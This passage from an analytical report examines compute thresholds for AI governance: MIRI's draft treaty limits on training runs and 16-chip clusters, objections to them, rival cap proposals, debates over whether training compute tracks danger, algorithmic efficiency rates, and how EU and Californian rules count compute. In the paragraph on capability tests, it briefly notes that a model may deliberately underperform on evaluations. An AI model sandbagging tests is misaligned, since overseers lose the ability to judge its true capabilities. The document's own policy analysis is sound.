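The definition also applies regardless of who owns the chips. If three small firms each keep an eight-chip H100 server in the same rented hall, the hall contains a covered cluster, although none of the firms can use the others' chips.

An owner could keep a covered cluster and use it for permitted work. Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every such cluster on their territory, bring it into a declared facility and give the technical body a register. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where they exist, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Moving any of the chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

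Most large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors. A university department with three servers might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely. According to the proposal, this would not be very onerous, since researchers already rent remote computing, but moving the chips could take longer than locating the large sites because the declared facilities may need more room. That makes 120 days look optimistic for small clusters.

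Governments could not break up a cluster to bring it under the limit. One alternative considered was to phase in the duty, so that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared within 10 days, those above 10,000 within the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would have matched the pace at which intelligence agencies can look for clusters, but it would also have given owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

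### The arithmetic behind 16 chips

The 16-chip threshold was chosen to fit the limits on training. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the calculation assumes that it achieves half of that.

- Speed achieved: 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
- Time to 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10^24 FLOP: a hundred times as long, or 2 years

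Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore reach the monitoring threshold in a week, which MIRI accepts as a small risk. Reaching the ban threshold would take two years without interruption. MIRI calls this "unprecedentedly long" and thinks somebody might notice.

The 16-chip limit protects the ban on training new models much better than the ban on improving existing ones through post-training, which include the most capable models in the world. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a group that started from a powerful model with public parameters could break the post-training ban in that time, using hardware it never had to declare. Halving the limit to eight chips would only stretch this to five months.

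MIRI had other reasons for setting the limit at 16 H100s. In mid-2025 these cost about $500,000, so hardly any individuals owned that many and nobody would acquire them by accident. MIRI likens such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university laboratory, so the limit would cover some ordinary academic clusters but not others. A lower limit would cover more laboratories and be harder to enforce, since small clusters are harder to find. MIRI already doubts that anyone can reliably monitor clusters of 16.

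Even so, the authors suggest that the technical body might have to lower the limit to eight. A note to *Article II* describes 16 as "likely still safe for some time yet", but twice the amount called clearly safe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares.

### The 2,000-year objection

When MIRI posted the draft on an online forum, one reader thought the cluster limit was far too strict. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader calculated that 16 H100s running at half their 16-bit speed would need about 2,000 years to match that, far longer than any ban is likely to last. None of those large runs had caused a catastrophe, so the reader saw no need to prevent smaller ones. The reader estimated that a limit of about 64 H100s would be safe enough if the aim was to keep a small cluster 50 years away from the frontier and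 algorithms became ten times more efficient.

One of the drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of training limit. The reader had measured the distance to the frontier, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower. The drafter also preferred to assume 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the 2,000-year estimate. Another participant doubted the allowance for algorithms, noting that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

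The reply's arithmetic is right. An undeclared cluster of 64 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, so anyone who accepts the ban at that level has good reason to reject the higher cluster limit. But the argument then depends entirely on the 10^24 threshold. Existing runs above it have done no great harm, which is decent evidence that the models companies have already trained are safe, but weaker evidence about what someone could train with the same computing power in ten years. The threshold was chosen with those later models in mind, and there is no way of showing that it is the right one.

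Another commenter objected that the limits might instead be too high, because 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can do that in 28 hours at its full 16-bit speed, and 16 of them could do it in under two hours on the drafters' assumptions. The commenter argued that no government could police computing on that scale, so any plan should avoid having to. If 10^20 FLOP were enough, the draft's limits on hardware would be nearly worthless. To address dangers of this kind, the draft also bans research into much more efficient training methods, but that ban would have to work before anyone discovered such a method.

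### Defining AI and AI chips

Scher and colleagues call their own definition of AI "possibly too broad". They adapted it from an American bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and it covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning". A broad definition does little harm in a whistleblower law, where it protects more employees, but in a ban it can make ordinary software illegal. They say they don't mean to include spellcheckers or image recognition, and would want better wording before anyone signed the treaty.

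In practice the training limits would not affect most such software, because a program like a spellchecker rarely takes 10^22 FLOP to train. The paper also cautions against defining AI too narrowly. If an agreement prohibited only machine learning, researchers who wanted superintelligence could look for another way to build it, and might find one that needs far fewer chips.

They similarly admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other hardware. Their definition refers to chips designed primarily for AI, but it includes graphics chips and can include hardware that could be repurposed. They leave a precise definition to a future annex. Until then they rely on speed, so an owner whose chips could train or run AI and exceed the cluster limit would have to accept monitoring, whatever the chips were for. Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", and many supercomputers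 are used for weather and physics.

The threshold could cover a large internet café. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If each gaming PC in the café has a graphics card worth a third of an H100, 49 of them make a covered cluster because they are in the same room. With cards worth a tenth, the café could have up to 160 PCs before its owner had to report them. MIRI considered people who own a few old games consoles, and they do fall below the threshold. A large café would be covered unless the annex contained an exemption.

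### Who could change the numbers

The thresholds are guesses, so the procedure for correcting them matters nearly as much as the thresholds themselves. The technical body could propose new thresholds for training and for cluster size, but the United States and China could each veto them. The body could also test new models in secret to see whether the training limits were still low enough.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general could immediately change the limits on training, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would appoint the director-general for four years, renewable once, and could dismiss him or her at any time. MIRI adds that the members would hold a review conference every three years, and that fundamental changes to the agreement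 would need consensus on the council.

Suppose someone published a method in March that trained equally capable models with a tenth of the computation. The director-general could immediately lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If China objected, the old threshold would return in April, and a declared cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach it in 12 days. But American inspectors could still refuse to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. For declared clusters, either government could in effect tighten the rules on its own, but both would have to agree to loosen them.

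A deadlock over the cluster limit would do more harm. If the two governments could not agree to lower it from 16 chips to eight, the smaller clusters would stay undeclared, and inspectors would have no site where they could withhold approval. A government unhappy with a new number could also leave the agreement with a year's notice, though the other members could spend that year making sure the departing government did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

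In theory, this is much faster than changing the thresholds in California or Europe. But owners could buy a cluster legally and find that they have to declare it the next day.

### Other proposals for a cap

Other campaigners have proposed simpler agreements. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Andrea Miotti and a co-author, is a worldwide ban on using more than a set amount of computing power to develop an AI system.

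In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) focus on enforcing such a cap through what they call a "Compute Pause Button". Their group includes Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. They worry about superintelligence escaping human control, and also about disinformation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and economic upheaval.

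| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Human extinction through superintelligence | Misuse and economic disruption as well as permanent loss of control |
| Training to be stopped | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | Above a threshold that experts would revise; they cite 10^25 FLOP from other proposals |
| Hardware to be watched | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | High-performance chips from the factory onwards; they cite clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s from other proposals |
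| Still permitted | Use of existing models, small runs, approved medium runs and special exemptions | Training below the threshold, and large-scale cloud computing for approved customers |
| Length of the halt | Until superintelligence can be built safely, possibly decades | Temporary |

The figures that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite were used in other proposals to trigger closer scrutiny, so they are not directly comparable with a ban, but they give a sense of the range. Their training figure is ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues chose. The gap is far wider for clusters. Their figure of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, more than 6,000 times the size of the largest cluster that an owner could leave undeclared under the MIRI draft. A company with 10,000 H100s would be well below that figure but would have 625 times the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters.

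The thresholds differ largely because each group intends them for a different purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues would build part of the limit into the hardware. Each chip would receive a budget of operations, count those it used, and slow down or stop when the budget ran out, until an authority issued a new licence. They think that a version using the chip's existing control software could be ready within a year, though a well-resourced owner might tamper with it. A tamper-resistant version would need several years of research. Once older chips had been replaced or retrofitted, a government could enforce a cap without judging from outside what a cluster was doing.

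Al Ramiah and colleagues are also more specific about when to lower the threshold. A panel of experts would meet regularly and compare models on a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched the previous best with a fifth of the computing power, the panel would have grounds to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a cap on computing power because they don't trust such tests to reveal every danger, and they would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They don't specify which tests the panel should use.

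## Whether training compute tracks danger

The thresholds in law and draft treaties differ widely, but they are all based on the assumption that a model trained with more computation is more likely to be dangerous. A rule that applies before training needs a substitute for measuring danger directly, and researchers disagree about how good a substitute training compute is.

### The case for counting operations

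*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the claim that training compute tracks danger, connecting the two in three steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and its failures will affect more people because more people will depend on it.

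The first step has the best evidence. Researchers have trained models of many sizes and fitted curves, known as scaling laws, to the results. In a simple version, C is training compute, and k and b are constants fitted to earlier runs:

loss ≈ k × C^(−b)

If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.

The other two steps are less reliable. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear abruptly. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

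They defend using training compute as a threshold mainly because it is practical. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. With a given training method, using less compute generally produces a worse model, so a developer gains little by cutting compute to stay under the threshold. The total also rises with cost. They estimate that the compute for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and for 10^26 operations $70 million, assuming rather cheap chip rental, so a threshold in that range spares most students and small firms.

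In their view, a threshold should work as a simple first test that picks out the models worth examining properly. European law similarly requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although having that many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful. For AI, the results of the examination would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could demand some precautions as soon as a model crossed the threshold, provided that the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

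The EU AI Act roughly fits this description, but the MIRI draft doesn't, because under its ban the crude measure itself largely determines what a developer may train.

### Hooker's objections and the reply

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, thought thresholds were a mistake even as a filter. Her July 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, which has an interest in how governments regulate its models, drew on the essay for its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

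Much of her evidence comes from a public leaderboard. Within about two years, the best scores among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Some of these small models beat very large ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

Such comparisons count parameters, though, and a smaller model can be trained on more data. By the rule of thumb, training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as training 176 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. The leaderboard therefore shows that parameter count is a poor guide, but not that training compute is.

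Hooker's objection about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, but a legislator needs to know at what point a model could help someone build a weapon. Researchers can predict some abilities fairly well, such as writing code, but others improve erratically, and many published curves are based on fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 as a threshold. A biological model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded the lower threshold that Biden's order set for such models by a factor of six, without appearing to pose a new kind of risk.

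She also argued that fixed limits suit stable quantities, such as alcohol in a driver's blood, but that the relation between compute and performance changes every year.

Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the existing rules. They accepted that the proxy was crude but argued that a crude filter is tolerable if a later examination corrects its errors. This answers only half of the objection, because an examination can clear a harmless model that the filter caught, but a dangerous model that the filter missed is never examined unless the law can reach it another way, as EU law can.

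Events since 2024 have supported each side on different points. Hooker's complaint that the thresholds applied to almost no existing model soon stopped being true, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. She was right that a fixed number would become outdated quickly, but the European threshold has done so by covering more and more models.

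She has been right about computation outside the main training run. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the first large run, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent. They also doubted that post-training could make a model more capable than others trained with far more compute.

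Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds using a similar claim, that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The research organisation Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. If that estimate is right, a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would put the weaker model first.

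Training compute still has some use as a measure despite one such reversal. Nobody expects a model trained with 10^21 FLOP to compete with either of those models. Compute is much better at separating models whose training compute differs by a factor of thousands than at ranking models within a factor of ten of each other, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds.

### How fast a threshold erodes

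As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If methods become g times more efficient each year, the time for the required computation to fall by a factor F is:

years = ln F ÷ ln g

Estimates of g vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their central estimate of g is therefore about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. They used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first large training run.

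According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. A sixfold annual fall is a moderate reading of that range. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, according to the same essay.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rates, a range of 16× to 60×. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and fits a line to the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It measures how quickly followers can match what a leading company has already done. One critic thought the estimates too high because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and test questions leak into training data. Newer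 models also tend to reason at greater length, so they need more compute to run, which offsets some of the saving in training. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that 3× was too low for catching up.

| Gain per year | Basis | From 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× | Moderate reading of Epoch AI | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
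| 16× | MIRI, low end | 0.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

The last column starts from the largest training runs at the time of the MIRI draft. At these rates, developers could reproduce a model of that class under the draft's 10^24 limit within six years, and perhaps within 18 months. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the draft's ban on research into more efficient training.

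Progress may also be much less steady than a yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch from an older kind of network called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Another change of that size could make a threshold that had held for years fail abruptly, rather than gradually as Heim and Koessler expected.

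The same analysis found that the gains depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. Confining developers to small runs might therefore slow them more than the headline rates imply. But the 72 per cent figure is for runs of about 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft's ban starts at a hundred times that, so the draft would still allow runs large enough to benefit from the efficient methods.

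A cap on training could slow the discovery of better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, which found that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. But once someone publishes such a method, smaller groups can use it too. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on efficiency research would have to cover people who select and clean text.

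Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but Heim and Koessler point out that this would cover smaller and smaller developers. Hardware also gets cheaper, with the computation a dollar buys doubling about every 2.1 years. Combined with a 3× yearly gain in efficiency, this divides the cost of matching a given model by about 4.2 each year, so a $70 million training run would cost about $1 million after three years. A regulator that lowered the threshold to keep covering that capability would require many start-ups and universities to comply. It could raise the threshold to spare them, but it would then accept more risk, unless experience had shown that such models were safe.

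### Capability from outside the training run

A rule that counts only pre-training compute leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning, which adds capability afterwards. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler would therefore lower the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning also needs fewer updates between machines than ordinary training does, which makes it easier to spread over several sites.

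Inference can improve results without any further training. If a model solves a programming task once in 20 attempts, running it 50 times gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50), assuming that the attempts are independent. The user must also be able to tell which answers work. For a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts take 10^17 operations. Sixteen H100s could do that in about a minute, even at a twentieth of their maximum 8-bit speed.

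This works well for code, which a computer can test, but much less well where checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory. Models can also reason at greater length before answering, or work as agents with tools and memory.

Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Biden's order impose no duties on inference. Ansari gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if the model can use more computation on each answer. Nobody has measured this trade-off in general, and it surely differs between tasks.

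Distillation lets a developer avoid much of the training by using another model's outputs. Training a "student" with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would fall below the MIRI draft's ban even if training the "teacher" that generated the text had taken 10^26 FLOP. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes the same way to stay under the European threshold, but notes that the Commission can also classify a model by its test results.

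Experiments support distillation mainly for small models. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared students trained on a teacher's reasoning with models trained on ordinary instructions, counting the computation for both training and use. Among models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the reasoning students were among the most accurate for the computation used. According to the paper, reinforcement learning usually does worse than distillation at these sizes and uses far more computation. The experiments did not include larger students.

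Distillation requires a teacher model, however, so it mostly spreads abilities that already exist. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to keep dangerous abilities in few hands, but less of a problem for a treaty meant to stop anyone from creating them, as long as no dangerous teacher model exists yet.

### When lowering the threshold stops helping

In August 2026 a MIRI researcher considered how these changes could defeat a treaty like MIRI's own. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a training threshold works only under two conditions. Advanced models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model that someone can train below the threshold must be harmless. He considers several ways in which these conditions could fail:

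| Development | Possible responses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train one model across many small sites | Limit memory or chips at unmonitored sites; ask internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for the traffic | Lower limits mean more intrusive searches, and skilled operators may disguise the traffic |
| Training becomes more efficient | Lower the threshold and restrict research | Control probably fails if one consumer chip is enough |
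| Longer inference makes models dangerous | Monitor inference | Inspectors may have to watch much smaller clusters |
| Research continues despite a ban | Track researchers and interview them | Researchers can move abroad, and governments may hide their own programmes |

Barnett considers continued efficiency gains almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method. He is less certain about inference. If dangerous results need a very large amount of it, only big clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

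The second response would work only for a limited time, because governments would have to reduce the 16-chip limit as fast as methods improved to stop undeclared clusters from becoming more capable. If efficiency improved 3× a year, they would have to halve the limit every seven or eight months and would reach a single H100 after two and a half years. At 60× a year, they would reach it in eight months. A research ban that slowed progress would give them more time, but Barnett expects such a ban to be hard to verify and much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves.

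Once a dangerous model exists, limiting training is no longer enough. Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which would fit within the 1,280 gigabytes that the MIRI draft lets an owner leave undeclared. Copies are easy to make, and no developer can prove to a rival government that it has deleted every one.

He recommends acting early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. Some of his proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, would be useful under many policies. But he counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" even if the danger is that somebody could modify it to help build a harmful successor. Under a definition that broad, uncertainty can justify almost any threshold, and governments cannot use his argument to choose between 10^23 and 10^25.

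### Other things a rule could measure

Capability tests measure danger more directly than training compute does. A tester can check whether a model helps with a cyberattack, however its developer trained it. But testing requires a model that already exists, so it can't help regulators decide whether that model's training should begin. Tests also miss abilities that testers fail to draw out, and a developer may make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. Heim and Koessler propose using a compute threshold to select which models to test.

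Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better training methods. If training had become ten times more efficient since a reference date, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^25. In principle, this would keep a threshold from eroding as methods improve, but researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the adjustment, and regulators would need to know companies' private methods. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now.

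Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Each year regulators would examine roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. The number of audits would stay manageable, but the cutoff wouldn't correspond to an absolute level of danger. If a fifth of one year's models were dangerous, at least half of those would go unexamined. A developer also couldn't know before training where its model would rank, so the method is unsuitable for a ban.

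A rule could instead cover companies above a certain size, or those that spend more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. It would apply to everything the company did, including reinforcement learning and inference, and would need less revision as training became more efficient. Its main weakness is that a regulator can't tell from a company's spending whether it is building a dangerous model, only whether it could. The rule could also miss a start-up that copies published methods and spends too little to qualify, or a secret government project whose accounts aren't public.

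Rules on inference would cover models in use. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that companies already sell the underlying technology for 15 of them, including token counts for each request, limits on use and controls on what agents may do. These ratings depend partly on judgement, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. They also apply to commercial providers, and none of the 20 methods was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware can avoid the provider's controls.

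Hardware thresholds would still apply to that person if they had enough hardware. They cover training, reinforcement learning and inference, because all three need chips, and an inspector can count chips without deciding which operations to include in a total. Because they count chips whatever their use, they also cover owners who do nothing dangerous. Their main weakness is in controlling the use of trained models. As Barnett notes, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so a hardware limit low enough to control its use would apply to a vast number of ordinary machines.

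## What counts toward a total, and how many models each line catches

The laws now in force count operations rather than chips. Developers have to estimate the total because it cannot be measured directly, and the result depends partly on which of their work they include.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

In its guidelines, the European Commission describes two common methods and lets developers choose. One works from the model, using the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter for every training token. The other works from the hardware:

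training compute = chips × seconds of use × maximum speed per chip × utilisation

Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is one of the few very large models whose developer published enough data to try both methods. Meta reported 405 billion parameters, about 15.6 trillion training tokens, 30.84 million hours of H100 time and utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent.

- From the model: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP
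- From the hardware, at 40 per cent utilisation: 30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16 per cent higher, probably in part because the chip hours include work that Meta had to repeat. The assumed utilisation can make a bigger difference. At 50 per cent, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the hardware figure rises to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 45 per cent above the other estimate. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. The choice of method does not matter for Llama, because every estimate falls between the European and American thresholds, but it could determine whether the law applies to a model close to either one.

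One of the Commission's examples suggests a much larger gap. The Commission estimates from 370,000 hours of H100 time that an unnamed 1-billion-parameter model took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other method, a model that small would need 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, and no other language model in the examples had more than 36 trillion. The chips probably ran well below 50 per cent utilisation or spent much of the time on something else.

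### What goes into the total

For the lower of the two European thresholds, 10^23 FLOP, a developer counts only the computation that directly changes the model's parameters. For the higher, 10^25 FLOP, the general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

California's definition, which New York now shares, includes later fine-tuning and modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Both laws are far less detailed than the guidelines, so some entries in the right-hand column are interpretation.

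| Item | European guidelines, for 10^25 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and trial runs | Excluded if they only taught the researchers something | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data | Included unless the data are public | Not mentioned |
| Attempts produced in reinforcement learning | Not named, but probably included | Reinforcement learning counts, but it is unclear whether producing the attempts does |
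| Fine-tuning by another firm | That firm has duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute | That firm has duties only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself |
| Merged models | Training of all the merged models counts | Not named, though merging may count as a modification |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Parameters that a model skips | Excluded, because only operations performed count | The same |

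**Failed and trial runs.** The guidelines exclude experiments, so a company could use 4 × 10^25 FLOP on them and 9 × 10^24 on the final model without having to notify the Commission. Including experiments would cover more companies with large research programmes, but someone would have to decide which model each experiment belonged to. The guidelines also exclude evaluations and red-teaming, which seems sensible because otherwise safety testing could push a model over the threshold. If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the compute used up to that copy counts, since the final model builds on it.

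**Synthetic data.** Suppose a developer uses a 500-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. It then trains a 40-billion-parameter model on that trillion tokens and 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Writing the data takes 10^25 FLOP and the training takes 2.6 × 10^24. The guidelines count the compute used to write the discarded text too, which puts the smaller model above the European threshold. If the developer had put all the text online for anyone to use, the 10^25 FLOP would not count. The Commission excludes the compute behind such text because people may be unable to tell it from other public data.

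**Reinforcement learning.** Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Counting the work of producing the model's attempts therefore adds a third to the total if the developer trains on every attempt. If it trains on only one in ten, it produces ten tokens for each one it uses, which takes 20 operations per parameter and raises the total from 6 to 26. This work probably counts towards the 10^25 threshold, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data, but probably not towards the 10^23 threshold, because producing an attempt changes no parameters. The guidelines exclude the computing power used to train a separate model to grade the attempts.

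If the original compute counted toward the total each time another firm fine-tuned a model, a regulator would be responsible for a vast number of near-copies. The European rule avoids this, and even a firm that exceeds the one-third limit has to document only its own changes and new data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But under this rule, a firm could make a large model noticeably more dangerous with a modest amount of training and have no new duties.

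Merging two models by averaging their parameters takes almost no compute. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP under the guidelines, even if it is no better than either original. A hobbyist who merged two downloaded models would probably still avoid a developer's duties, because the rule for modifiers is based on the compute they used themselves. The guidelines don't specify whether the original training counts once or twice when the merged models are fine-tuned versions of the same model.

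**Distillation.** The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model but count the compute it uses to generate private text for the student. Suppose a student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters generated all 5 trillion of the student's training tokens, that would add 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total would still be only a little over half the European threshold. Counting the teacher's training would put the student over the threshold, along with every other small model trained on the same teacher's answers.

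New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. California's definition, which New York has since adopted, has no clause covering them.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the parameters in use, and 6 × 10^25 if it counts all of them. The lower figure is correct, and the Commission offers the formula only for some models that use all their parameters for every token. But an outsider who knew only the model's full size would overestimate its training compute by a factor of 18 and wrongly place it above the European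 threshold.

### Proposals for closing the loopholes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways developers could make a more capable model while staying below a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while Biden's order was still in force and before the Commission published its guidelines.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
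|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None, but a developer can split one large run into two smaller ones | Count fine-tuning that exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute |
| Reusing an existing model as a teacher | Up to 10 times | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every student whose teacher is above it |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76 per cent | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
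| Using more inference for each request | About 100 times, or 1,000 to 10,000 times for mathematics and code | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

The 15 per cent figure comes from a scaling law. About 14.4 per cent more training compute lowers a model's loss by 2 per cent, which Pistillo and Villalobos treat as the smallest reliable improvement. They would ignore fine-tuning below that, partly because regulators couldn't track it all. At the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. However, their rule would miss a method they cite that greatly improved a model's practical performance with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute.

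Little evidence supports the tenfold reduction for reused models. Most of the distillation examples are small or old models, such as versions of Google's BERT, and the savings in reinforcement learning come from earlier game-playing and control tasks. A regulator who applied the same factor to today's largest models would be extrapolating far beyond these cases. A rule covering every model distilled from a large one would avoid the need to choose a factor, but officials would have to know where each developer got its training text.

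The repair for inference would be the hardest to apply, because a customer can often choose how much computing to spend on an answer. The same model could then fall above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. In one example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 per request instead of 10^11, and Pistillo and Villalobos would count it as a 10^26 model. (They treat this as a thousandfold increase in inference, though it is ten-thousandfold.)

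The Commission has since treated two of the four techniques differently. Its one-third rule for modifiers is more than twice as permissive as the 15 per cent proposal, and the Commission excludes the teacher's training rather than treating it as a reason to cover the student.

### Models above each threshold

Most public counts rely on Epoch AI's records. The figures below for 2020 to 2023 and the forecasts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which used Epoch AI's list of notable models. A model is notable if it is expensive, widely cited or used, historically important, or the best at some task.

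| Training compute | End of 2020 | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | Mid-2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast for end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 2 | 29 | 54 | At least 324, notable or not | – | – |
| Above 10^24 | 0 | 8 | 19 | – | – | – |
| Above 10^25 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 33 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

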